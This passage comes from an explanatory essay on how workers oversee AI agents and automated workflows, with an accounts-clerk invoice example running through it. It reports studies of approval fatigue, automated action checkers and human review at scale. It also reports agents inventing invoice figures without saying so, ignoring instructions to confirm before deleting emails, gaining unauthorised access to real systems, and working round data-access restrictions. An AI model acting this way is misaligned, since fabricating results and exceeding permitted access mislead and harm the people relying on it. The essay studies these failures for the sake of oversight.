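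At a high level, people and agents shared 83% of their steps. But the agents wrote programs for almost everything, with a program-use rate of 93.8%, even for slides and logos, which people made with tools such as PowerPoint and Figma. Someone who builds a spreadsheet on screen sees each change as it happens, but a program produces it all at once, so any checking has to come afterwards. Wang and colleagues saw people deliberately check intermediate results more often when they worked through programs.

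The agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the human workers'. Some failures were ordinary, such as miscalculating or failing to convert a file, but others were hard to see in the result. One agent couldn't read the figures in images of bills, so it invented plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble reading company reports the user had supplied and looked for reports online instead.

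A written record of the agent's steps didn't necessarily expose this. When the researchers converted the recorded actions into plain-language steps, the descriptions often just repeated the user's instruction. One step described a script that extracted data from five receipts, but the agent had made up all five entries. A log entry reading "extracted the invoice total" would be just as unhelpful to the clerk if the agent had invented the total.

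The agents cost far less than people and, on tasks that both completed successfully, took 88.3% less time. That time saving shrinks if someone has to check the work. The freelancers in the study could use AI tools, and did so in about a quarter of their recorded workflows. Those who used AI to assist with a particular step worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, but those who used it to automate the whole task were 17.7% slower and spent their time reviewing and debugging instead of doing the work.

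The slowdown is weak evidence against automating whole tasks. Going by the percentages, about nine workers used AI for a step and only about three for a whole task. The workers also chose how to use it, and Wang and colleagues note that people with less expertise in a task were more likely to automate all of it. The agents date from 2025, so current ones would leave less to correct. Each freelancer did a task only once, whereas the clerk's workflow might process thousands of invoices after one careful check.

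In another trial, dividing the work by step was more successful. An agent had failed at a data analysis because it couldn't navigate the folders. After a person collected the files, the agent completed the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than the human worker alone. Dividing the work this way also gives the person a natural point to check what goes into the next step.

### Is it enough to test the outputs?

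People successfully use a lot of software that they couldn't explain. The clerk has presumably never read the purchasing system's code, and judges it by whether the orders are right. On this view, a worker only needs to try the workflow on some examples and compare the results with what should have happened. The clerk is well qualified to do that, and the test would also catch mistakes that a summary hides.

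Judging an automation by its output works best when mistakes are visible, as with a misplaced button on a web page. According to *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, researchers and companies have favoured such visual tasks because they assume non-experts can judge a program by its output alone. Office workflows often fail less visibly. *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026), which concerns workflows for generating images, distinguishes crashes from "silent faults", in which the workflow finishes normally but produces a wrong result.

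The faulty 2% condition is silent in this sense. If last month's invoices included no large overcharge, a trial on them would not reveal the fault. Testing invoices one at a time would also miss a double payment made when a supplier sends a reminder with the same invoice attached. A clerk who checks only the payments would not notice a step that copies every invoice into a folder open to the whole firm. And the AI step may read a smudged total correctly in the trial but misread one next month.

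Better test cases would catch many of these faults. For an order of £1,000, the clerk could create test invoices for £979, £981, £1,019 and £1,021, which are just inside or outside the 2% tolerance. The workflow would pay the £1,021 invoice, making the mistake obvious. But the clerk would choose those amounts only after learning what the tolerance is, so testing the outputs well requires some knowledge of the workflow's rules.

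People don't always test this thoroughly, even when they have the skills. Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, watched 16 people with varying experience correct faulty database queries, usually with ChatGPT available. To check their corrections, 13 traced the logic, 13 ran the query and looked at the results, and only three compared individual rows with the requirements. Two said they would have built small test databases if they had had time. Of the 37 completed answers, 24 were correct.

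An AI model could do more of the checking. On the same queries, one model that Sullivan and colleagues tested made correct repairs 90–100% of the time without human help. The clerk could ask a model like that to look for mistakes in the condition or to invent tricky invoices to test it with. The model would probably find the reversed subtraction, since "differ by more than 2%" makes the intention clear. But it couldn't find a breach of the new-supplier rule unless somebody had told it the rule.

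When a workflow changes, software can also pick out the cases that the new version handles differently. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences*, asked 107 people to choose between similar sets of home-automation rules. Some saw the rules themselves or the differences in their wording, while others saw the situations in which the rules would behave differently. For long and complex sets, people who saw differences in behaviour chose correctly more often and took about as long. The method relies on home-automation rules having relatively few possible situations, so it wouldn't cover everything an AI step might do with an invoice. But it would work for the clerk's 2% condition. After the agent changed 2% to zero, the clerk would see that only invoices up to 2% below the order were treated differently, and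 that the workflow was still paying every overcharge.

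## Approving actions one at a time

A worker who can't fully check a workflow in advance can add an approval gate before each important action. The automation then waits at the gate for a person to accept or reject the action. With a gate before the payment step, the clerk's faulty 2% condition would do no harm as long as the clerk spotted and rejected each overcharge. But people tend to read approval requests less carefully as the requests pile up.

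### How an approval gate works

Suppose the workflow is ready to pay Harlow Ltd £1,100. If it has a gate, it stops before scheduling the payment and sends the clerk a message describing it, with buttons to approve or reject it. According to n8n's *Production AI Playbook*, a guide to building such gates, the message can go to Slack, Microsoft Teams or email, and the builder can limit how long the workflow waits for an answer.

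What happens next depends on the clerk's response:

- **Approved:** the workflow schedules the payment.
- **Rejected:** the workflow does whatever the builder chose for rejections, such as adding the invoice to a list of disputes.
- **Timed out:** the workflow resumes without a decision, and the builder must have told it what to do. n8n suggests waiting two to four hours for routine approvals, then passing the request to a backup reviewer.

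The timed-out branch is easy to get wrong. If the builder checks only whether the clerk rejected the payment, the payment will go through when the clerk doesn't answer. In the guide, the workflow avoids this by first checking whether it received any answer.

An agent that chooses its own steps might try to make a payment at any point. For such agents, n8n lets the builder require a person's approval each time the agent tries to use a particular tool. The software enforces this even if the agent ignores its instructions, which makes it a stronger safeguard than a written instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to.

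An approval message also needs to include the facts required to check the action. "Pay Harlow Ltd £1,100?" doesn't show that the order was for £1,000, so a clerk could read it carefully and still approve an overcharge.

### Few public workflows have a gate

Tang and colleagues looked for approval gates in their 6,003 public n8n templates. They traced how an AI step's output could reach an outside action, such as sending an email or updating a database, and recorded what came between the two.

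| Between the AI step and an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval on at least one path | 167 | 2.78% |
| Automated logic, such as a condition or format check | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Neither | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path to an outside action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable AI step | 372 | 6.20% |

Of the 4,268 workflows in which AI output could reach an outside action, 3.9% had a human approval step. That figure may overstate the protection, since a workflow counted even if only one path required approval. But the count included only explicit approval steps, so it may miss workflows that leave the decision to a person in other ways, such as by saving a draft email for someone to send.

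Automated error handling was more common, appearing in some form in 1,829 workflows, but most templates still had none. The researchers could tie it to the AI's output in 684 of those workflows. The most common settings let a workflow continue after a failed step or retry the step. Neither would help if the AI misread an invoice total, because the step would appear to have succeeded.

One template, which does a job similar to the clerk's, reads invoices uploaded to Slack, looks for duplicates and compares each invoice with existing records. If a case is unclear, it prompts a person to mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or to archive it. Tang and colleagues point out that these checks don't fully verify the extracted details against the original invoice. A wrong but plausible total could therefore enter the records without anyone seeing it.

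These figures describe public templates, many of which may be tutorials or demonstrations. A firm might add an approval step before using one for real payments. The files contain workflow designs, not records of live runs. They also don't record whether a person or an agent built each workflow, so the study can't show whether agents leave out approval steps more often than people do.

### Approval fatigue

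Most of the evidence on how people respond to approval requests comes from software developers, whose coding agents may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. They rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than an isolated command.

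Most of the commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. A 97% approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people are careless.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. This is approval fatigue, in which repeated requests wear down a person's attention until approving becomes a habit.

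Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about the risks clearly doesn't prevent careless approval, though it may not cause it either.

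Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people may be reluctant to admit that they don't read what they approve.

Even an attentive person may struggle to judge a request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in working products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, 31 of which involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a short script may look routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. An accounts clerk approving a payment has an easier task, because suppliers and amounts are familiar, but still needs to see the order and know whether anyone has confirmed the bank details.

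Many users eventually turn off some or all approval requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the software not to ask again about certain commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

### People against an automated checker

Anthropic's alternative is "auto mode", in which a separate AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. To compare this with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

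According to Anthropic, only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The automated checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

| | Person rejected | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding human review to the checker would therefore have caught 6 more commands, raising the total from 937 to 943. Another 110 would have got past both.

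People also rarely rejected the commands the checker missed. They rejected 5% of them, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that commands the checker struggles to recognise are often hard for people to recognise too.

Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The checker's performance didn't change with session length.

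There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and developers protecting their own files might read more carefully. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch fewer than half as many as the checker.

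The experiment also leaves out harmless commands. A checker could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything, so its value depends on how much ordinary work it interrupts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's earlier account of the system, reports that the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' normal use.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and an AI model graded the harm.

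For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. In an earlier account, it acknowledged that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

### Automation bias

Approval fatigue can explain why the testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, but it can't easily explain why about 83% approved a dangerous command early in a session. Automation bias, or trusting the machine's suggestion too readily, probably played a part. An agent's request is in effect a recommendation, and if its earlier requests were sensible, the person has some reason to trust the next one and may check it less carefully. Some testers may also have misunderstood the command, or cared little about what happened in a test environment.

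Automation bias can also lead people to miss a problem because the software hasn't flagged it. If an automated checker takes over the clerk's approvals, the clerk may assume that any payment it lets through is correct.

In Yan's experiment, people outside the software industry readily approved actions they had never requested. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and other errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages. Each approval request described the action in plain language.

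One group of participants decided on all 18 actions and approved 40% of the seven that were out of scope. For another group, an AI model let some actions through and referred ten to each participant, including all seven out-of-scope ones. This group approved 46% of the seven. Seeing fewer requests didn't make people more selective, although 18 requests may have been too few to cause much fatigue.

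These participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. The plain descriptions and the large share of out-of-scope requests probably helped them. Not every approval was a mistake. In the group that decided on every action, 88% allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group's approval rate falls to 32%.

Participants said they felt highly in control under every arrangement Yan tested, even though they let through many actions outside the task. Employers therefore shouldn't treat workers' sense of control as proof that a gate is working.

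Approval rates can mislead employers too. n8n advises that if a reviewer approves 99% of a workflow's outputs, the firm can probably replace the gate with occasional spot checks. This makes sense if the workflow is nearly always right, but an inattentive reviewer could also approve 99%. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. The clerk's manager would need to re-examine some approved payments to tell whether a high approval rate reflected accurate outputs or careless review.

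### Can a checker tell what the worker wanted?

A checker that recognises dangerous commands may still miss ordinary actions that the worker doesn't want. Paying Harlow Ltd £1,100 isn't inherently dangerous, but it would be wrong if the order was for £1,000 or if nobody had phoned to confirm the bank details.

In Anthropic's tests, an early version of its checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

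The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic designed it this way so that the agent couldn't persuade it to approve an action. But the checker can't apply a rule that the user never mentioned.

Some checkers can apply a permission well when it is in writing. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight checkers on 160 cases in which identical actions were sometimes permitted and sometimes forbidden. For instance, a refund might be allowed while an employee had authority to issue it, but not after a manager withdrew that authority. Two checkers judged all 160 cases correctly. Another, designed to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions.

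So the objection applies mainly to wishes that nobody has written down. If the clerk adds the rule about phoning new suppliers and a record of completed calls, a capable checker could probably apply the rule. An ordinary condition in the workflow probably could too, and it would be more predictable.

Checkers can also block legitimate work. On a separate set of 1,215 access requests, one of the two checkers with perfect scores wrongly refused 174 of the 767 that were permitted. Similar errors in an accounts office would delay payments the firm owed its suppliers.

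The best argument for having a clerk approve each payment is that the clerk knows things the checker doesn't. A clerk who remembers that nobody has phoned Harlow can stop the payment even if the clerk never wrote down the rule. But that knowledge helps only if the clerk notices that Harlow is new.

### Who sets the checker's rules

When a workflow requires the clerk to approve each payment, the clerk can judge each one differently. An automated checker needs general rules written in advance, possibly by someone other than the clerk.

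In Claude Code, Anthropic writes the instructions for interpreting an action and deciding whether the user has authorised it, and these are the same for everyone. Customers can edit which places the checker treats as trusted, which kinds of action it blocks, and which exceptions it allows. The defaults include more than 20 rules for blocking actions. A firm can add rules that block an action even when an employee explicitly requests it. Administrators can make auto mode the default or disable it.

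Auto mode also suspends some permissions the user has already granted, such as a standing permission to run any Python program, which would let commands bypass the checker. When the checker blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. If it finds another way without asking, the user may not realise that a rule changed how it did the work. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval.

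This arrangement is spreading beyond developers. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Administrators of larger corporate accounts would get notice before the default changed for their organisations.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents, including Claude Cowork and ChatGPT, in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers that offered little transparency or control. They found no way to approve actions in advance in ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode.

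Letting workers write the rules did not solve this in Yan's experiment. A third group, of 35 participants, chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions the agent asked about. Overall, the group blocked 40% of out-of-scope actions, compared with 60% among people who decided on every action and 54% among those with an automated reviewer. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between 40% and 60% remained statistically reliable.

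The categories were broad, which may partly explain why participants were reluctant to choose "never". A ban on spending would have blocked the airport ride that the task required. But a ban on accessing private information would have blocked only unwanted actions, and just 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants had to set the rule before they knew what the agent would ask to do.

If the clerk had permission to edit the rules, they could write a narrower one, such as "never pay an account that nobody has confirmed by phone". This would settle the decision in advance without stopping payments to established suppliers.

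## Watching running workflows and stepping in

If nobody approves each payment, the clerk has to supervise the invoice workflow instead. This is less work on most days, but the workflow may repeat a fault dozens of times before the clerk learns of it.

To step in, a clerk has to notice the fault, work out its cause, stop the workflow before it does more damage, undo the damage already done, and repair the workflow. Problems at one stage affect later ones. For example, a clerk who stops the workflow quickly but misjudges the cause will restart it with the fault still there.

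### One fault from start to finish

The workflow with the reversed condition sends undercharges to the clerk and pays every overcharge. Suppose it starts in early March and handles 100 invoices a week, two of which overcharge the firm by more than 2%.

The first overpayment doesn't look wrong. Every step ran, so the activity page records a success. Good error handling, which most public templates lack, wouldn't catch the overpayment either, because no step produced an error. The clerk looks through the day's payments each afternoon, but £1,100 is an ordinary amount for Harlow Ltd and the list doesn't show the order. Harlow has no reason to complain, because it received the amount it asked for.

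If the clerk compares five random invoices with their orders each week, the chance of finding one of the two overcharges is only about 10%. The chance of having found one would take seven weeks to pass 50%, and by then the workflow would have let through 14. A report listing every invoice beside its order, with the largest differences at the top, would expose the fault in the first week. The report would have to calculate the differences independently, because reusing the workflow's condition would hide the same overcharges.

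Suppose nobody notices until late May, when a manager compares the spring's spending with its orders. The workflow has now accepted 24 overcharges.

The clerk starts by opening the Harlow run and checking what each step received and produced. The AI step might have misread the invoice, the connector might have found the wrong order, or the tolerance might be too loose. The AI step read £1,100, which matches the invoice, and the connector returned £1,000, which matches the order. The condition received both correct figures and still sent the invoice for payment, so the mistake must be there. The clerk can get this far without reading any code, but only if the software kept the figures. If an agent chooses its steps on each run, the Harlow run might not explain the other 23.

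Turning the workflow off stops it from scheduling more payments but doesn't necessarily cancel those already scheduled. If the workflow pays each invoice 30 days after receiving it, about eight of the overcharges are still unpaid and the clerk can cancel them. If it pays on receipt, there are none left to cancel. While the workflow is off, someone must process 100 invoices a week by hand, and the clerk may no longer remember how. The clerk might therefore be reluctant to turn it off on a mere suspicion.

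The other 16 invoices have already been paid. The clerk has to ask the suppliers for refunds or credit notes and correct the accounts. The clerk also has to find out whether anyone else has used the wrong figures, perhaps in a budget or a forecast.

Finally, the clerk asks the agent to make the condition catch differences in either direction. The clerk then runs the new version on every invoice since March, with payments switched off, and checks that it flags all 24 overcharges.

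### Can workers who don't program make the repair?

Some encouraging evidence suggests that the clerk's knowledge of invoices may matter more for diagnosis and repair than being unable to program. In a study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks at nearly the same rate as software engineers. According to a summary on Anthropic's *Economic Research* page, people who knew the task's subject well also recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings.

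Success in that study meant achieving what the person set out to do, with evidence such as passing tests. The clerk's workflow could have passed such tests in March if nobody had thought to include an overcharge. The result is therefore more relevant to repairing a known fault than to noticing a silent one.

Some workers now depend on the agent for all repairs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews about work at 58 companies that use Claude. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), it describes a quality inspector at a chemical plant who had never programmed but built software to monitor filtration rates. The inspector learned only from Claude that the software was written in Python. The operations director at a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard in the same way but dropped the idea after working out the costs.

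### More output than anyone can read

A worker who runs several agents has more to watch than the clerk does. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They found that by August 2026, agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. According to a Korean summary of the study on the PyTorchKR forum (2026), this count adds together the hours of agents working in parallel, excludes waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumes that every employee works 40 hours a week.

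*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. This means that the agents were mostly idle, not that employees spent 80% of their time answering them. Idle agents are not necessarily bad, and *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. For someone trying to stay in control, an agent that waits is safer than one that goes ahead without an answer. But people with a queue of waiting agents are also tempted to answer hastily or let the agents continue alone.

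The researchers also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents produced in a week. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers assumed that each token equals 0.75 words and that people read 250 words a minute:

reading hours = tokens × 0.75 ÷ 250 ÷ 60

An hour of reading therefore covers 15,000 words, or 20,000 tokens. The last column below works backwards from the reported hours.

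| Employee's department | Weekly reading time | Share of a 40-hour week | Implied tokens per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% | 240,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% | 520,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% | 860,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% | 8,480,000 |

A week has only 168 hours, so an engineer couldn't read it all even without sleeping. Nobody needs to read every word, and automatic tests can check some of the code. But checking takes longer than reading. A finance employee who compares each figure with its source will cover far fewer than 250 words a minute.

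Ten hours a week of reading at full speed would cover less than a quarter of the finance employee's output. The mistakes the employee catches therefore depend heavily on what they choose to read, and Anthropic's staff increasingly build tools to help them choose. The share of interactive sessions spent managing agents, which the researchers call "meta-work", rose from 10% to 22%. Meta-work includes writing reusable instructions, planning and reviewing the work of other agents, and building dashboards to monitor them. These percentages are approximate because an automatic classifier produced them from one-line summaries of 2,000 sampled chats.

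As an example of meta-work, Hochstein mentions an agent that sorts requests from other agents. This would be useful because agents are bad at conveying urgency. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. But a sorting agent also determines what its user sees. If it ranked Harlow's overpayment as routine, the clerk would be no better off than with the original list.

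Colleagues' agents also add to what people have to read. Huxiu's account of the company interviews describes heavy users of Claude who sent IT staff seven pages of AI-written instructions or used Claude to email the whole company. One colleague replied that they weren't going to read the AI emails.

Anthropic is an unusual workplace because it makes the agents its staff use, and one employee described constant pressure to use Claude for everything. The company also tripled in size within a year, which makes it harder to isolate the effects of AI, and it published only summary figures, which outsiders can't reproduce. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. But most American employees don't currently use AI every day, so the six-to-one ratio is weak evidence about a typical accounts office. The reading problem could still arise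 there, since it occurs wherever output grows faster than the time available to check it.

The study did include people who do the clerk's job. Anthropic's accounts payable staff processed more invoices, according to a report on the study by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, but the number of invoices processed doesn't show whether the payments were correct. The reversed condition in the clerk's workflow would raise that number, because each overcharge the workflow pays is one less invoice for a person to investigate.

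### Do experienced users supervise better?

People who use agents a lot supervise them differently from beginners. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), published in February, analysed how people used Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of their sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's stretch of work after a message from the user.)

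People who stop approving every step could be making a sensible change, saving their attention for moments that need it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupted more during complex tasks and when something seemed unusual. They may not have lost much by switching off approvals, since people approve nearly all permission prompts and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous ones.

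But interruptions can increase without anyone watching more closely. A person who approves each action can stop the agent by rejecting its next request, but once approvals are switched off, they have to interrupt it. So part of the increase is probably people interrupting actions they would previously have rejected. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, on which agents go wrong more often. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

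The interruption rate also doesn't show how many faults people miss. Suppose an agent goes wrong in ten turns out of 100, and its user interrupts nine of the 100. The user might have caught nine of the ten faults, or interrupted nine turns that were going well and caught none. To find out, someone would have to judge which turns needed an interruption.

Among Anthropic's own users, the number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The drop is just as ambiguous, since the agents may have needed less correction or the users may have paid less attention. Together, the figures show that experienced users check fewer actions in advance, but not that they catch more of the faults.

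A coding agent's user is also usually nearby. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most interruptions probably came from someone waiting for the result. Even the longest 0.1% of turns lasted a little over 45 minutes in January 2026. An office workflow can run for months, often while nobody is at work, so an alert or a delay before payment helps the clerk more than quick reactions do.

### Twice the output and less human review

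*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest record of what happens to checking as output grows. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague traditionally reviews before it is added to the main program.

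The firm reached the target after ten months, and reviewing changed along the way.

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a review containing a person's comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The firm's pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

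Human review declined because of the volume of changes, not because reviewers were more lenient with AI-written ones. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written changes were just as likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion.

Despite this decline, the share of changes that undid an earlier one (reverts) did not rise. Developers were also not especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks. The study of Anthropic's staff similarly found no difference in how often developers deleted or reverted agent-written and hand-written code when it compared code by the same person, in the same month and the same part of the program.

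These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They also fit the possibility that much of the lost human review had been catching very little. But developers revert a change only after they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to remove it. They often patch small bugs instead, and if code gradually becomes harder to maintain, there may be no single change to remove. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The firm's label for AI-written work may also favour safer changes.

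A percentage also hides some of the extra work. The share of changes that were reverted fell slightly, but the number of reverts per developer was about 1.4 times what it would have been without AI, because there were so many more changes.

In the clerk's office, the equivalent of a revert is asking a supplier for a refund. The clerk asked for none from March until late May because nobody had noticed an overpayment, so a manager who judged the workflow by refund requests would have thought it was working perfectly.

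He and his colleagues studied only one firm, which was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on AI tools. They regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than an average. Developers also have an advantage over the clerk when undoing an action. Reverting a code change is often quick if nothing else depends on it, whereas recovering a payment requires the supplier's cooperation.

### Faults that nobody noticed

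People can miss a fault even when the records are complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of its hacking abilities. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet.

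Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of these tests and reported three incidents in July 2026. In August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it came across a set of transcripts the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider search then covered about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged, and Anthropic found no further cases as serious.

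In these specialised tests, Claude ran without some of the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, and few accounts clerks will face anything similar. But a company with expert staff, full transcripts and its own AI models still took about seven months to find one incident, which shows that logs are of little use until somebody searches the right part of them.

In a more ordinary example from the interviews at companies that use Claude, one company's chief investment officer discovered that AI-generated financial forecasts were based on outdated assumptions, according to Huxiu. This kind of fault is also silent, and only someone who knows the assumptions have changed is likely to notice it.

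Agents can also turn a visible problem into a hidden one. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites and systems, including submitting a form it should not have submitted and getting around restrictions on data access. In most cases, Claude couldn't complete a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations while it checked its security and monitoring.

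The tasks Anthropic described in detail were mundane, such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data. According to PyTorchKR's summary of the report (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about what the agent could do might have prevented some of the failures, but that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. The report is a collection of cases, so it doesn't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary offices.

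An agent that stops when it can't proceed helps its supervisor notice the problem. Suppose the purchasing system is down and the invoice workflow can't look up Harlow's order. A fixed workflow with no fallback would fail at that step, and the clerk would see the failure on the activity page. An agent that keeps going might take the amount from an old email and schedule the payment. The clerk could prevent this if the software let the agent read order amounts only from the purchasing system and automatically held any invoice without a matching order.

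## What happens to the skills needed to take over

A clerk who had to go back to matching invoices by hand after three months of automation would probably manage. After five years, the clerk might be slow or forget steps, and a colleague hired in the meantime might never have matched an invoice by hand. Both are examples of deskilling, which means losing the ability to do a task unaided, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task.

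These skills matter even if the workflow never stops. The clerk could trace Harlow's overpayment only because they knew how the workflow should have treated the invoice. Someone without that knowledge could look through the same records and see nothing wrong.

### Bainbridge's argument

Psychologists described this problem long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considered industrial plants that ran automatically while a human operator stood by. Designers automated whatever they could, often because they thought people were unreliable. The operator had to watch the automatic system, take over when it failed, and do any tasks the designers didn't know how to automate.

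Taking over demands more skill than ordinary operation, because something has usually gone wrong and the standard responses may not work. Automation removes the practice that builds this skill. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated system may be no more skilled than a beginner when they take over. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators also learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, so Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice.

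An operator who takes over must also know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived up to half an hour before taking control to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do that.

Many of the operators Bainbridge described had run their plants by hand earlier in their careers, but their successors would not have that experience. The paper's final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators intervene so rarely. When discussing how much skill matters to people, Bainbridge mentions operators at one automated plant who switched the process to manual during night shifts unless managers were present.

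The paper bases its argument on earlier research and contains no new experiment, but the argument has held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

In an accounts office, the clerk needs no fine physical control and can usually pause the workflow for an hour to think, so those parts of the argument don't apply. The points about knowledge still do, because the workflow handles the routine invoices and leaves the clerk with the odd ones, which are harder to judge for someone who rarely sees a normal invoice.

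### Lost, never learned or not used

A worker may perform badly without an automation for several reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| What has happened | In the accounts office | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The worker has lost the skill | A clerk who matched invoices for ten years can no longer do it reliably | Practice or retraining |
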